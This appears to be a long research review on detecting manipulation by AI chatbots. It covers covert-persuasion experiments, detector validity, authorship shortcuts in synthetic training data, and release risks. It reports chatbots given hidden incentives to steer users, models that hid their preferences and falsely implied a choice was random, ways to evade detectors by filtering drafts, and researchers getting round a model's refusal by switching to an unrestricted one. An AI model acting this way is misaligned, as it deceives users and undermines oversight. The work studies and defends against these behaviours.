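On public policy, instructions to manipulate more than tripled the rate of cues but raised the share who switched by only about 3 points. They also made little difference to behaviour. 40 percent of participants signed a petition after explicit steering, compared with 39 percent after non-explicit steering and 34 percent after reading the cards. This is the best evidence that cues add little, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. But the sample is small, so the true effect on switching could be anywhere from a drop of about 3 points to a rise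 of 10.

Explicit steering had more effect on the other topics. On health, it persuaded 55 percent to switch, compared with 41 percent for non-explicit steering. On finance, it was no better at getting people to switch. But among those who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted fund, 49 percent moved much further towards it, compared with 42 percent for non-explicit steering. Nobody rated the cues in these conversations. The cues may have caused the differences, or the ban on deception may have weakened non-explicit steering.

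The researchers also compared individual policy conversations. People were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour in the chatbot's favour when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned others or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These correlations don't show that the cues caused the difference, because a chatbot may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. In that case, the resistance explains both the appeal and the lack of change. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested.

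None of these comparisons separates manipulation from honest persuasion, because no human participant talked to a chatbot that argued openly and fairly, which might have changed as many minds. Participants didn't find the covert chatbots especially one-sided. On public policy, they rated the chatbot's balance at 3.5 out of 5 after explicit steering and 3.7 after non-explicit steering.

### What PUPPET measured

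Shen and colleagues studied everyday requests for advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. Their taxonomy, PUPPET, separates whether an adviser is manipulating from whether that is wrong. An adviser is more manipulative the more it hides its aim, exploits a weakness in someone's judgement and tailors its approach to that person. Whether this is wrong depends on whose interests it serves and circumstances such as how vulnerable the person is and whether they can reverse the decision.

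The taxonomy includes five kinds of hidden incentive: making users dependent on the chatbot, putting productivity before wellbeing, extracting personal data, selling something, and shaping opinions. Each has a harmful and a prosocial version. With a lonely user, for example, a chatbot could secretly encourage either reliance on itself or healthier ways of coping.

Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss such a question with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. In the six conditions, the chatbot had a harmful incentive, a prosocial one or none, and its advice was either generic or based on the participant's personal profile. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief were twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful incentive.

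The group then gave GPT-4o detection prompts from earlier projects, including MentalManip and CLAIM, and compared its verdicts with how far each person's belief had moved. The correlations for those two were −0.02 and 0.04. The best measure, a rating of how persuasive the chatbot was overall, reached 0.137, which accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in belief change. Shen and colleagues conclude that models can learn to detect manipulative strategies, but that these strategies do not track how far people's beliefs change. They did not train a detector themselves, so their claim that models can learn to detect these strategies relies on other people's work.

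The second part is also less secure, because the comparison ignores the direction of change. Suppose a chatbot is steering two people towards agreeing with a statement, and both start at 50. If one moves to 70 and the other notices the pressure and moves to 30, both count as a change of 20 points. Changes after neutral advice count too, although they may come from information the person was glad to have. A detector could therefore identify every attempt at manipulation and still score close to zero on this test. A fairer test would correlate the detector's verdicts with movement towards the hidden goal.

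GPT-4o's judgments may also have been wrong. When two trained annotators labelled the tactic in 98 messages, they chose the same label for only 55 percent. Errors in identifying tactics would weaken the measured correlation between tactics and belief change, even if the tactics had a strong effect.

Shen and colleagues also asked four models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change was between 0.38 and 0.46, far higher than for the detection prompts, but the predictions were poor in absolute terms. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points, so always predicting no change would give an average error of 15.7. GPT-4o's average error was 14.3 points, and Llama 3.1 70B's was about 16.

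Some of the correlation may not come from the chatbot's words. A person who starts at 95 has little room to move up, so the initial rating helps predict how much their rating will change. The conversation also includes the participant's own replies, in which they may say they have changed their mind. Testing the models on the initial rating alone, and then on the chatbot's side of the conversation alone, would show how much each contributes.

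### Eight weeks of covert argument

In both experiments, participants had come to talk about the subject on which the chatbot was meant to influence them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity. They built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an unmodified assistant, and some of this second group finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

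| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Plausible range for that shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

Covert argument had little chance to work because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people assigned to the covert version never saw it mentioned. This was despite the researchers adding economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page after five weeks to make the subject more likely to come up.

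Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people whom the argument reached by dividing the average effect by the increase in the share who had heard it at least once. That share was 51 percentage points higher in the covert group, so the estimate is 0.034/0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention is probably much weaker than a sustained argument. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while people might have heard the covert argument weeks before its effect was measured.

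The contrast between 1 point and 21 points combines differences in how often people heard the argument, how long it was and how recently they had heard it, so it doesn't show that hiding an aim makes an argument less persuasive. An earlier test on the same platform supports this reading. The researchers gave the assistant a similar instruction, to present social media favourably, but paid participants to discuss that topic with it. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income, and the shift was still 0.10 three weeks later.

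A detector trained on manipulative tactics might not flag either version of the basic income argument, because a brief remark in favour of the policy needn't appeal to guilt or fear, or create false urgency. The remark is objectionable because the assistant chose its side to oppose the user and didn't tell them.

### When every conversation is an opportunity

Customers come to a shopping assistant for a recommendation, so it easily gets a chance to steer them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book to receive after the study. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The last column gives the average share of each participant's named books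 that were actually sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
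| Chatbot tried to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot was considerably less persuasive when it hid its aim, but it still persuaded many more people than a neutral list did, and few of them noticed. The weak result for covert argument about basic income is therefore not evidence that a hidden aim has little effect when it concerns what the user is asking about. A choice of book is also easier to influence than a political opinion, because little is at stake and the reader may have no favourite.

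Changing someone's choice doesn't necessarily harm them. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were presumably about as good as the others. When offered a dollar instead of their book, readers the chatbot had tried to persuade were about as likely as the rest to keep the book. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of readers in the persuasion groups who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points.

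A large effect does not imply manipulation either. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people in which AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, mainly because it supplied more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A detector trained on whether people changed their minds would flag much honest argument, such as a doctor's explanation that convinces a patient to take a medicine they need. It would also miss crude attempts at manipulation that people reject.

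### Do tactic detectors miss the point?

The evidence supports the claim that a count of tactics doesn't measure influence. A developer who halves the number of guilt trips in a chatbot's replies can't assume that the chatbot has become half as influential. The evidence doesn't establish the broader objection to detectors, which is that they are meant to stop people from being misled but the tactics they find don't determine whose mind changes. The health results from the DeepMind study are consistent with manipulative instructions having a substantial effect, and PUPPET's near-zero correlations would be possible even if tactics worked.

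A label can also be useful even if it doesn't predict a change of belief. After the preliminary study described earlier, Smith and colleagues ran an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For some of them, the interface identified and explained the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the chatbot's aim.

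This is the strongest evidence that naming tactics can protect people, but the interface also revealed the incentive and interrupted the conversation with a disclosure users couldn't skip. Either might account for most of the benefit. The researchers could separate these explanations by showing one group only the incentive and another group tactic labels on randomly chosen replies. If random labels worked as well as accurate ones, general suspicion would be the likely cause.

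In the bookshop experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels disclosed the chatbot's aim but reduced the choice of sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The labels may have had little effect because they didn't explain how the chatbot was steering the reader. But people may also care less about commercial influence on a free book than about harmful advice.

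### Failed manipulation can still wrong someone

Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his family would be ashamed of him for not buying life insurance, and he ignores it. His beliefs haven't changed and he has lost nothing, but the company that set up the chatbot still tried to get his money by bypassing his judgement. He could reasonably object to that, just as he could to a lie he didn't believe. On Noggle's 1996 account, the attempt is manipulation whether or not it works.

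*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* calls this "process harm" and distinguishes it from "outcome harm", which requires a change in belief or behaviour that is bad for the person. Failed attempts are worth detecting even for someone who cares only about outcomes, because the same chatbot will talk to other people and some of them will give in.

The argument from process harm justifies flagging a tactic only if the tactic is manipulative. A truthful warning does not wrong anyone just by being frightening, and DeepMind's rater did little better than chance on borderline cases like this. If a detector often mistakes honest warnings for manipulation, process harm does not justify its false alarms.

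Under DeepMind's definition, manipulation always involves some process harm, even if its outcome is good, but PUPPET leaves open whether secretly steering someone towards healthier habits is wrong. Four of PUPPET's six conditions involve manipulation, and in two of those the incentive is prosocial. Before labelling any data, people building a detector have to decide whether it should flag manipulation with a prosocial aim.

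### Which label each use needs

| Use of the detector | Main target | Where the labels can come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning a user during a conversation | Tactic | Readers who label individual replies |
| Reviewing complaints about a conversation | Tactic | Readers who see the conversation and know the relevant facts |
| Checking whether an operator has a hidden agenda | Intent | Comparisons of replies with and without the suspected goal |
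| Deciding whether a system is dangerous | Effect | Experiments with people |

A warning about manipulation has to reach the user before they decide, so it can't depend on whether the reply changes their mind. It needs to point to something in the reply that the user can assess, and should state the hidden aim if the system has that information. An attempt to manipulate someone is grounds for complaint even if it fails, though whether it succeeded may affect the remedy.

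Intent is harder to establish from a single conversation. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) proposes ten categories of hidden intention that could serve as labels, including commercial steering disguised as neutral help. But a model's replies seldom reveal why it chose what it did. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models picked between activities and almost never disclosed that their own preferences had influenced the choice. Some models decided in their private reasoning to pick an option deliberately, then gave the user the impression that the choice was random.

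Comparing many conversations is more promising. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors send a chatbot the same questions over time and look for changes in its political slant. Jiang and colleagues similarly record which product a model recommends before it has a sales goal. Neither method requires a visible tactic in any reply, but auditors can find bias only on the subjects they ask about.

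The effect of manipulative tactics matters most when regulators or developers have to judge how much harm a system could do. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The number of guilt trips a detector finds doesn't show whether a system meets that condition. Effects also vary between groups of people. In the DeepMind study, participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons of belief and behaviour.

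Researchers can label synthetic dialogues for tactics, if readers check the labels, and for intent, because they wrote the instructions. Labels for effect have to come from experiments with people, since a simulated customer has nothing at stake. Ethics rules rightly prevent researchers from seriously harming participants, so the available measurements of effect cover fairly mild manipulation, such as advice about an imaginary investment, and reveal little about the cases where a detector would be most valuable.

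## Whether a detector learns manipulation or the style of machine writing

Suppose two flatmates both want the larger bedroom, and a researcher asks a model to write a manipulative conversation between them. If the researcher asks for an obvious guilt trip, one flatmate might say, "After all I've done for you, you'd take the big room?" Readers will agree that this is manipulative, but it sounds like a line from a play. A request for subtlety might instead produce, "You're hardly ever home, so I told the landlord we'd sorted it." That sounds more like a real flatmate, but readers could reasonably disagree about whether it is manipulative.

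Researchers can't easily make dialogues both natural and reliably labeled, because the wording that convinces readers a label is correct often makes the dialogue sound staged. Even dialogues that meet both conditions can teach a detector to recognize machine writing instead of manipulation if a model wrote all the manipulative ones and people wrote all the harmless ones.

### What subtlety does to the labels

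The same trade-off appears in synthetic news. In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had language models alter news articles at three levels of severity, then had another model rate a sample of 216. More severe alterations matched the requested type of error more clearly, averaging 4.9 to 5 out of 5 at the highest level. But fluency fell as severity rose, to between 2.6 and 4.0 for severe contradictions.

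Jiang and colleagues told nine open-source models, acting as shop assistants, to push the operator's option. The models did so in 54 percent of replies, but in only 26 percent when they were also told to hide the goal and sound neutral. A researcher who labelled the second group of replies by their prompt would mislabel nearly three in four. With the added instruction, the models still used customers' money worries to push the option, but no longer used distress more than calm.

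Human readers can't always correct such labels. Two annotators judged whether each of 50 pushes came from a hidden goal. One was right 56 percent of the time and the other 66 percent.

### Checking, grading and filtering

Having people read every dialogue and keep only the ones whose label they confirm makes the labels more reliable, but mostly by removing the subtle examples. Suppose a model writes 1,000 dialogues from a prompt that demands subtlety, 600 of them are manipulative, and readers notice the manipulation in 300. The filtered set then has 300 correctly labeled manipulative dialogues but lacks the other 300, which a detector would be most useful for finding.

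Using two groups of readers would let a researcher keep more of the hard examples without guessing at their labels. One group would see the manipulator's instructions and the relevant facts, such as whether the flatmate had spoken to the landlord, and decide whether the dialogue is manipulative. The other would see only the transcript, and the share of this group who notice the manipulation would measure how difficult the example is.

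Graded labels also preserve some of the doubt that yes-or-no labels remove. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation by language models, rates each of 15 strategies from 0 to 10, and 14 trained annotators scored 1,680 of its samples. But the researchers chose the conversations using an automatic rater's results, so manipulation that the rater missed may be underrepresented.

Researchers can include this kind of doubt in a detector's training labels. If six out of ten readers see manipulation in a dialogue, the researcher can set the target at 0.6 and use the loss −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the detector assigns to "manipulative". This loss is lowest when p is 0.6, so training moves p toward the share of readers who saw manipulation.

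Another option is to avoid doubtful cases from the start. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes 53,333 synthetic dialogues about computer security and chemical harm. The speakers' personas are plausible in both harmful and harmless requests, so a persona doesn't reveal the label, but the model writing the dialogues was instructed to avoid grey areas. This is sensible for training data, but a test set made the same way would leave out the cases where a detector is most likely to fail.

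Researchers should test detectors at several levels of difficulty and report a score for each. Adnan and colleagues did this for harmless conversations and found that their scam detector raised false alarms more often on the ones written to resemble scams. A single average would have hidden this difference.

### A perfect score from the wrong rule

Suppose a research group has a model write 1,000 manipulative dialogues and collects 1,000 harmless ones written by people. The group trains a detector on 1,600 of the dialogues and tests it on the other 400. A detector that labels every machine-written dialogue manipulative and every human-written one harmless would get all 400 right.

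Once the detector can recognise machine writing, further training does little to teach it to recognise manipulation. When it assigns a probability of 0.999 to every correct label, the average loss is 0.001, and recognising guilt trips could hardly reduce it further. Adding more dialogues of the same two kinds won't help, and neither will cross-validation, because authorship predicts the label perfectly in every part of the data.

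A company then runs the detector on 10,000 conversations with its chatbot, 100 of which are manipulative. The detector flags all 10,000 because a language model wrote the chatbot's side of each one. Someone else runs it on 1,000 conversations between people, 100 of which are manipulative, and it flags none.

| Test | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 held-out dialogues, 200 manipulative | 200 | 100% | 100% |
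| 10,000 chatbot conversations, 100 manipulative | 10,000 | 1% | 100% |
| 1,000 conversations between people, 100 manipulative | 0 | none flagged | 0% |

Few of the projects described so far face this extreme version of the problem. In ChatbotManip and SE-VSim, the same models wrote both classes, and MentalMAD adds variants of both harmless and manipulative dialogues. Milder versions are harder to avoid, because a model may write differently when it is told to write manipulation, and because each model distorts abuse in its own way, as GPT-4o did by softening the bullying.

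### How easily a classifier recognises machine-written dialogue

The authorship rule is a danger only if a classifier can learn it, and for dialogue this is easy. In *SPADE*, Li, Han and Yuan (2024) wanted to detect bots posing as customers. They started with 616 hotel-booking dialogues in which one person had played the customer and another the agent. From these, they used GPT-3.5 and Llama 70B to produce 14 synthetic sets by several methods. They masked identifying details such as hotel names so that a classifier couldn't rely on them.

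An automatic judge approved more than 95 percent of the dialogues in every set for qualities such as naturalness and coherence. But the classifiers, given only the customer's lines, easily distinguished model-written lines from human-written ones.

| How the models wrote the customer's lines | Approved by the automatic judge | Best classifier's macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrasing the human dialogue | 99.5–99.8% | 0.959 |
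| Writing the whole dialogue from the customer's goal | 97.7–100% | 0.991 |
| Two models conversing | 99.1–99.8% | 0.998 |
| Writing only the customer's next reply | 95.8–96.7% | 0.954 |

The best classifiers were two simple ones, logistic regression and a small neural network, which used features like word frequencies, sentence length and readability. The best macro F1 on paraphrased dialogues rose from 0.63 with only the customer's first line to 0.88 with four lines. A manipulation detector usually reads whole conversations, so it has plenty of text to learn the author's style from.

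Checking that dialogues seem natural to readers doesn't stop a detector from learning the style of machine writing. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, who couldn't reliably distinguish machine-written news from news written by people. Even when a dialogue seems natural to a reader, a classifier can identify it as machine-written from its word frequencies. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) suggests this is because machine-written texts resemble one another much more closely than human-written texts do.

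But a classifier that learns in this way picks up something narrower than "machine writing". When Li and colleagues trained the small neural network on dialogues written from a goal, its F1 was 0.91 on conversations between two models but only 0.59 on paraphrased dialogues. Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, likewise found that trained detectors of machine-written text do very well on familiar material and much worse on unfamiliar material. A manipulation detector that relies on authorship may therefore flag every conversation with one chatbot and hardly any with another, which could look like a difference in how manipulative the two chatbots are.

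### Crossing the author with the label

The held-out dialogues in the example can't expose the problem because people wrote all the harmless ones and a model wrote all the manipulative ones. A detector that flags manipulation and one that flags machine writing would give the same answers on them. The test also has to include harmless dialogues written by a model and manipulative dialogues written by people, and the researcher should calculate the share of dialogues flagged in each of the four groups.

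| Group | Flagged by a perfect manipulation detector | Flagged by the authorship rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, written by people | 0% | 0% |
| Manipulative, written by people | 100% | 0% |
| Harmless, written by a model | 0% | 100% |
| Manipulative, written by a model | 100% | 100% |

The difference in flag rates between the two harmless groups measures the size of the shortcut. The difference in flag rates between manipulative and harmless dialogues by the same kind of author shows how much the detector has learned about manipulation. With 100 dialogues per group, each rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem.

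Fake-news researchers have already run this test. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on true and false news by people plus false news by ChatGPT, so every machine-written article in the training data was false. Aristombayeva and colleagues tested two detectors trained on true articles by people and false ones by models, as in the worked example. Both groups created the missing category, true machine-written news, by having a model rewrite true articles without changing the facts. The table shows how often each detector called an article false.

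| Detector | True, by people | False, by people | True, by a model | False, by a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large, in Su's study | 19% | 78% | 76% | 99.9% |
| ReMBERT, in Aristombayeva's | 35% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| mDeBERTa, in Aristombayeva's | 22% | 96% | 59% | 89% |

Having a language model rewrite true articles raised the share that ReMBERT flagged from 35 to 100 percent, which made the detector useless on machine-written text. mDeBERTa relied less on whether a machine had written the article, and it still flagged false machine-written articles more often than true ones. But its error rates would also be unworkable for monitoring a chatbot. If a manipulation detector had the same rates and 100 of 10,000 conversations were manipulative, it would catch 89 of them and wrongly flag about 5,800 others, so only 1.5 percent of its flags would be correct.

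Neither detector failed on false news written by people, although the worked example might suggest that they would. They may also have learned something about falsehood. However, the true articles came from news sites, while the false items were claims and stories in the form in which they had circulated, so the two sets differ in source and tone as well as accuracy. ReMBERT may instead have flagged whatever didn't read like an ordinary news article.

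For a manipulation detector, the cleanest way to fill the missing groups is probably also to have a model rewrite dialogues that people have already labelled, because dialogues from another source would differ in subject and setting too. But rewriting can remove the manipulation, for example by softening a guilt trip too much, so people would need to check that the manipulative dialogues still deserve their label.

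### Why deleting the telltale words is not enough

One possible fix for a detector that relies on style is to remove the words that reveal the author. Yuvraj Verma (2026) tried this in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, using a popular fake-news collection with a similar authorship problem. All its true articles come from one news agency and its false ones from other outlets. The agency's name appears in 99.2 percent of the true articles and almost none of the false ones.

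Removing the name, the topic field and duplicate articles lowered F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981. F1 was still 0.926 after Verma also deleted the 1,000 most informative words, because the agency's style appears in everything it publishes. On a separately built collection of political claims, the classifiers ranked false claims above true ones only slightly more often than chance.

DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, beat the word-counting classifier on the original collection, but when the topics changed, its average precision fell by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the simpler model. Its near-perfect validation score did not predict this drop. Word counting isn't reliable either, as its success on COVA's phrase-based labels suggested.

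However, a detector may not use a pattern that is present in its training data. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) examined synthetic multiple-choice questions whose correct answers differed slightly from the wrong ones in features like sentence length. A model trained on the original questions relied on these patterns no more than one trained on paraphrases that removed them. This is a reason not to assume that detectors use such patterns, but it is weak evidence that shortcuts are harmless. The patterns were faint, and both models had learned little, since they answered at most 30 percent of the questions correctly when guessing would give 25.

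Researchers can test whether a detector depends on a feature by changing only that feature and checking whether the detector's output changes. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't affect the classification. It writes each pattern as a small program that returns true or false for any text, and another model then edits texts to test whether the classifier relies on the pattern. Jiang and colleagues had a model paraphrase the replies in their test set without using the most predictive phrases, such as "given your". Their detectors' ranking score fell by only 3.2 points, so the detectors didn't rely mainly on those phrases.

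### Giving both classes the same authors

The most direct remedy is to have the same model write a matched benign dialogue for every manipulative one, about the same subject and at about the same length, so that authorship doesn't help a detector predict the label. When Su and colleagues added ChatGPT's rewrites of true news to the training data of a fake-news detector, RoBERTa-large, the share of true machine-written articles it wrongly classified as false fell from 76 to 9 percent. The share of human-written false news it caught rose from 78 to 84 percent.

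Using several generators makes it less likely that a detector learns one model's habits, but only if each generator writes both manipulative and harmless dialogues. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier can identify which model wrote a text with very high accuracy. If GPT wrote most of the manipulative dialogues and Llama most of the harmless ones, the detector could again learn to recognize authorship instead of manipulation.

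Jiang and colleagues balanced their data more thoroughly than most. Their detection sets have equal numbers of positive and negative replies for every combination of scenario, model and type of customer message. To check this, they trained a classifier on the customer's message alone, and it scored exactly 50 percent. In the same kind of check on Verma's fake-news collection, a classifier using only the topic field reached an F1 of 1.000. Builders of dialogue datasets could easily run this check by training a classifier on only the target's lines or the opening greeting, neither of which should reveal much about the label.

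Prompts need as much variety as generators. Jiang and colleagues also trained a detector to tell whether a sales push came from an operator's instruction. On replies written under an open instruction to sell, it ranked an instructed push above a spontaneous one about 95 percent of the time. When the instruction was to hide the goal, this fell to 61 percent, and on models absent from its training data it fell to 53 percent, close to chance. The detector had apparently learned how models write when they are openly told to sell. Using several styles of instruction in a training set of the same size raised the 53 percent to 84 percent.

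A drawback of balanced sets is that half their dialogues are positive. On a more lopsided set, where 9.1 percent of replies were exploitative, exploitation detectors that also read the customer's message had an average precision of 67 to 69 percent. This is far better than chance, but much lower than you would expect from their scores of around 90 percent on the ranking measure used for the balanced sets.

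### Earlier comparisons with human examples

Synthetic training examples remain worse than human ones even when a classifier can't use authorship to predict the label. In *The Parrot Dilemma*, Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues (2023) compared synthetic and human examples on ten classification tasks, including politeness, emotions and condescension. For each task, they started with a tenth of the human-labelled examples, up to 500, and enlarged this set in steps with either more human examples or imitations by GPT-4 or Llama 2. The models wrote imitations for every class, so authorship couldn't predict the label.

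Human examples generally worked better on balanced yes-or-no tasks and on the sensitive tasks, condescension and offensive language. The condescension result is the most relevant to manipulation because both condescension and manipulation depend on tone and on who has power over whom. Synthetic examples did better on two tasks with many classes of unequal size, one of which covered 13 emotions. But the researchers had balanced the classes before generating the synthetic examples and had not balanced them for the human ones. They think this explains most of the advantage.

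*LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets* (2024), a study of toxicity detection, reached a different result on condescension. Synthetic examples helped classifiers recognise condescending language but not toxicity in general. This is compatible with the earlier result, because synthetic examples can be less useful than the same number of human ones and still better than none.

Synthetic data probably failed on toxicity because it lacked variety. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) trained models to rewrite toxic text politely and found that those trained on synthetic insults did up to 30 percent worse than those trained on human ones. The models that generated the insults had repeated the same few. Manipulation relies less on particular words, so the problem may be smaller there, but a model could just as easily repeat a few stock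 guilt trips. All these comparisons used long-outdated models, and nobody has repeated the ten-task comparison with manipulation included.

### Testing on conversations between people

If every test dialogue is synthetic, the test can't show how a detector behaves on human conversations, however carefully the data is balanced. For example, *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. The classifier did badly on real images, but comparing classifiers by their scores on synthetic images could not have revealed this. This was possible because a neural network can easily tell synthetic images from real ones, as it can with dialogues.

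A small real test set can catch the worst failures. Twenty manipulative conversations between people would reveal the failure of the detector in the worked example, since a detector with a true recall of 80 percent would almost never miss all twenty. Measuring recall to within 5 points would take about 250. The set also needs harmless conversations between people in the same setting. Researchers must not use any of the set to choose prompts, generators or thresholds, or its score will also become too optimistic.

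## Misuse of synthetic manipulative text and decisions about releasing it

Other researchers need to see the dialogues a detector was trained on to check it properly, but manipulators could use the same dialogues. Contro and colleagues call this a dual-use problem. The risk depends on what a project publishes: the dialogues, the prompts that generated them, a model trained to write like them, or the detector. Each is dangerous only to the extent that it gives manipulators something they couldn't get from a general-purpose model.

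### What each release adds

Synthetic dialogues give a scammer little help with writing messages, because a model can write as many new ones as the scammer wants, tailored to a particular target. The published dialogues also don't show which lines work, since nobody has tried them on real victims. Scam organisations have better material. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficked low-level workers. The insiders described detailed playbooks, which senior staff revise, and weeks of training in how to use them.

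Human ratings of manipulative dialogues may be more useful to a manipulator than the dialogues. The ratings in ChatbotManip, for example, could help someone find manipulation that readers failed to notice. Detector builders also need those examples because readers missed the manipulation in them.

The prompts used to generate the dialogues save time, but most of their content, such as a scenario, a goal and the name of a tactic, is easy to reinvent. They matter more if they include wording that gets a model to comply when it would otherwise refuse. For COVA, the dataset in *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection*, Lochstampfor and Roy first tried Anthropic's Claude, which wouldn't play a scammer properly even when they explained the research. They switched to an open model that had no such restrictions and ran on a single consumer graphics card. Prompts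 that overcome refusals therefore mainly help people who want to use the strongest commercial models, and they may stop working when the company updates the model.

The method of generation also affects the risk. ChatbotManip's template prompts a model to write a whole conversation, so the output is a script with an invented victim. In COVA and SE-VSim, the scammer model writes one message at a time in reply to another speaker. This model is much closer to a working scam chatbot, because a real person could take the other speaker's place. Releasing prompts and code from two-model projects therefore calls for more caution than releasing a script template.

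A model trained to manipulate gives the most direct help to someone who wants to manipulate people. They don't need to find a prompt that works, and if the weights are public, no company can monitor the model's use or withdraw it. Researchers working on detection seldom need to publish such a model, because other groups can train and test detectors on its output.

A manipulator could use a detector to choose messages that evade it. In ChatbotManip's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about 4 percent of the manipulative dialogues. If a manipulator could check 1,000 similar drafts with it and send only the ones it missed, about 40 would remain. The detector would catch none of the manipulation that reached people, even though its published recall would still be 96 percent. The remaining drafts might also be milder and less effective, in which case the detector would have reduced the harm somewhat.

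Limiting the number of queries and hiding exact scores make this kind of selection harder. But these limits don't work for detectors that run privately on people's own phones, like the small one Deol and colleagues built, because a manipulator with a copy could check as many drafts as they liked.

In 2025, romance scammers had little need to evade the available filters. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested three widely used moderation tools on several kinds of scam, with 250 synthetic dialogues for each. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6 percent of the tax scams but only 2 percent of the romance-baiting dialogues, which build affection before a fraudulent investment offer. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8 percent of the romance-baiting dialogues, but always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking a teasing compliment for harassment. The tools checked one message at a time, and the dialogues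 stopped before anyone asked for money, so most messages looked harmless.

### Is ChatbotManip too small to be dangerous?

Contro and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their dataset to train a more sophisticated manipulator. They argue that the dataset is too small to train one effectively, which greatly reduces this risk, but they didn't test this.

Results from other projects cast doubt on the argument. *Can a Large Language Model be a Gaslighter?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuning open models on 2,000 synthetic gaslighting conversations cut their resistance to gaslighting by about 29 percent, while safety training with paired safe replies raised it by about 12 percent. ChatbotManip has only 450 dialogues whose prompts named a tactic, so this result doesn't prove that it is large enough to have a similar effect.

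ScamGPT-J is a closer comparison because it was trained on 812 conversations, about as many as ChatbotManip has. Tan and colleagues built it to warn people, but it learned to write a scammer's lines, and volunteers found most of its replies in real scam chats believable. Believable replies aren't necessarily effective, and GPT-J was already an old model. But a few hundred dialogues can evidently change what a model writes, because the model can already hold a conversation and the examples only have to change its behaviour.

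A better defence of the release is that similar dialogues are easy to produce. Ordinary models wrote the released dialogues on request, and anyone able to train a model on them could generate more.

This defence could weaken as more commercial models decline to manipulate, as GPT-6.1-sol mostly did in the study by Jiang and colleagues. An old dataset might then contain text that the best current models would no longer write. But people who have downloaded older open models can keep using them, so the dialogues are unlikely to become scarce soon.

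The gaslighting result also suggests that releasing manipulative dialogues with matched benign ones would help defenders more than releasing the manipulative ones alone. Safety training paired each manipulative reply with a safe one, and manipulators have little use for the safe replies. Including matched benign dialogues also prevents the authorship shortcut.

### How persuasive ordinary models already are

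AI doesn't need training on manipulative dialogues to be persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the study of debaters and canvassers, the AI persuaders were general-purpose models prompted to supply information.

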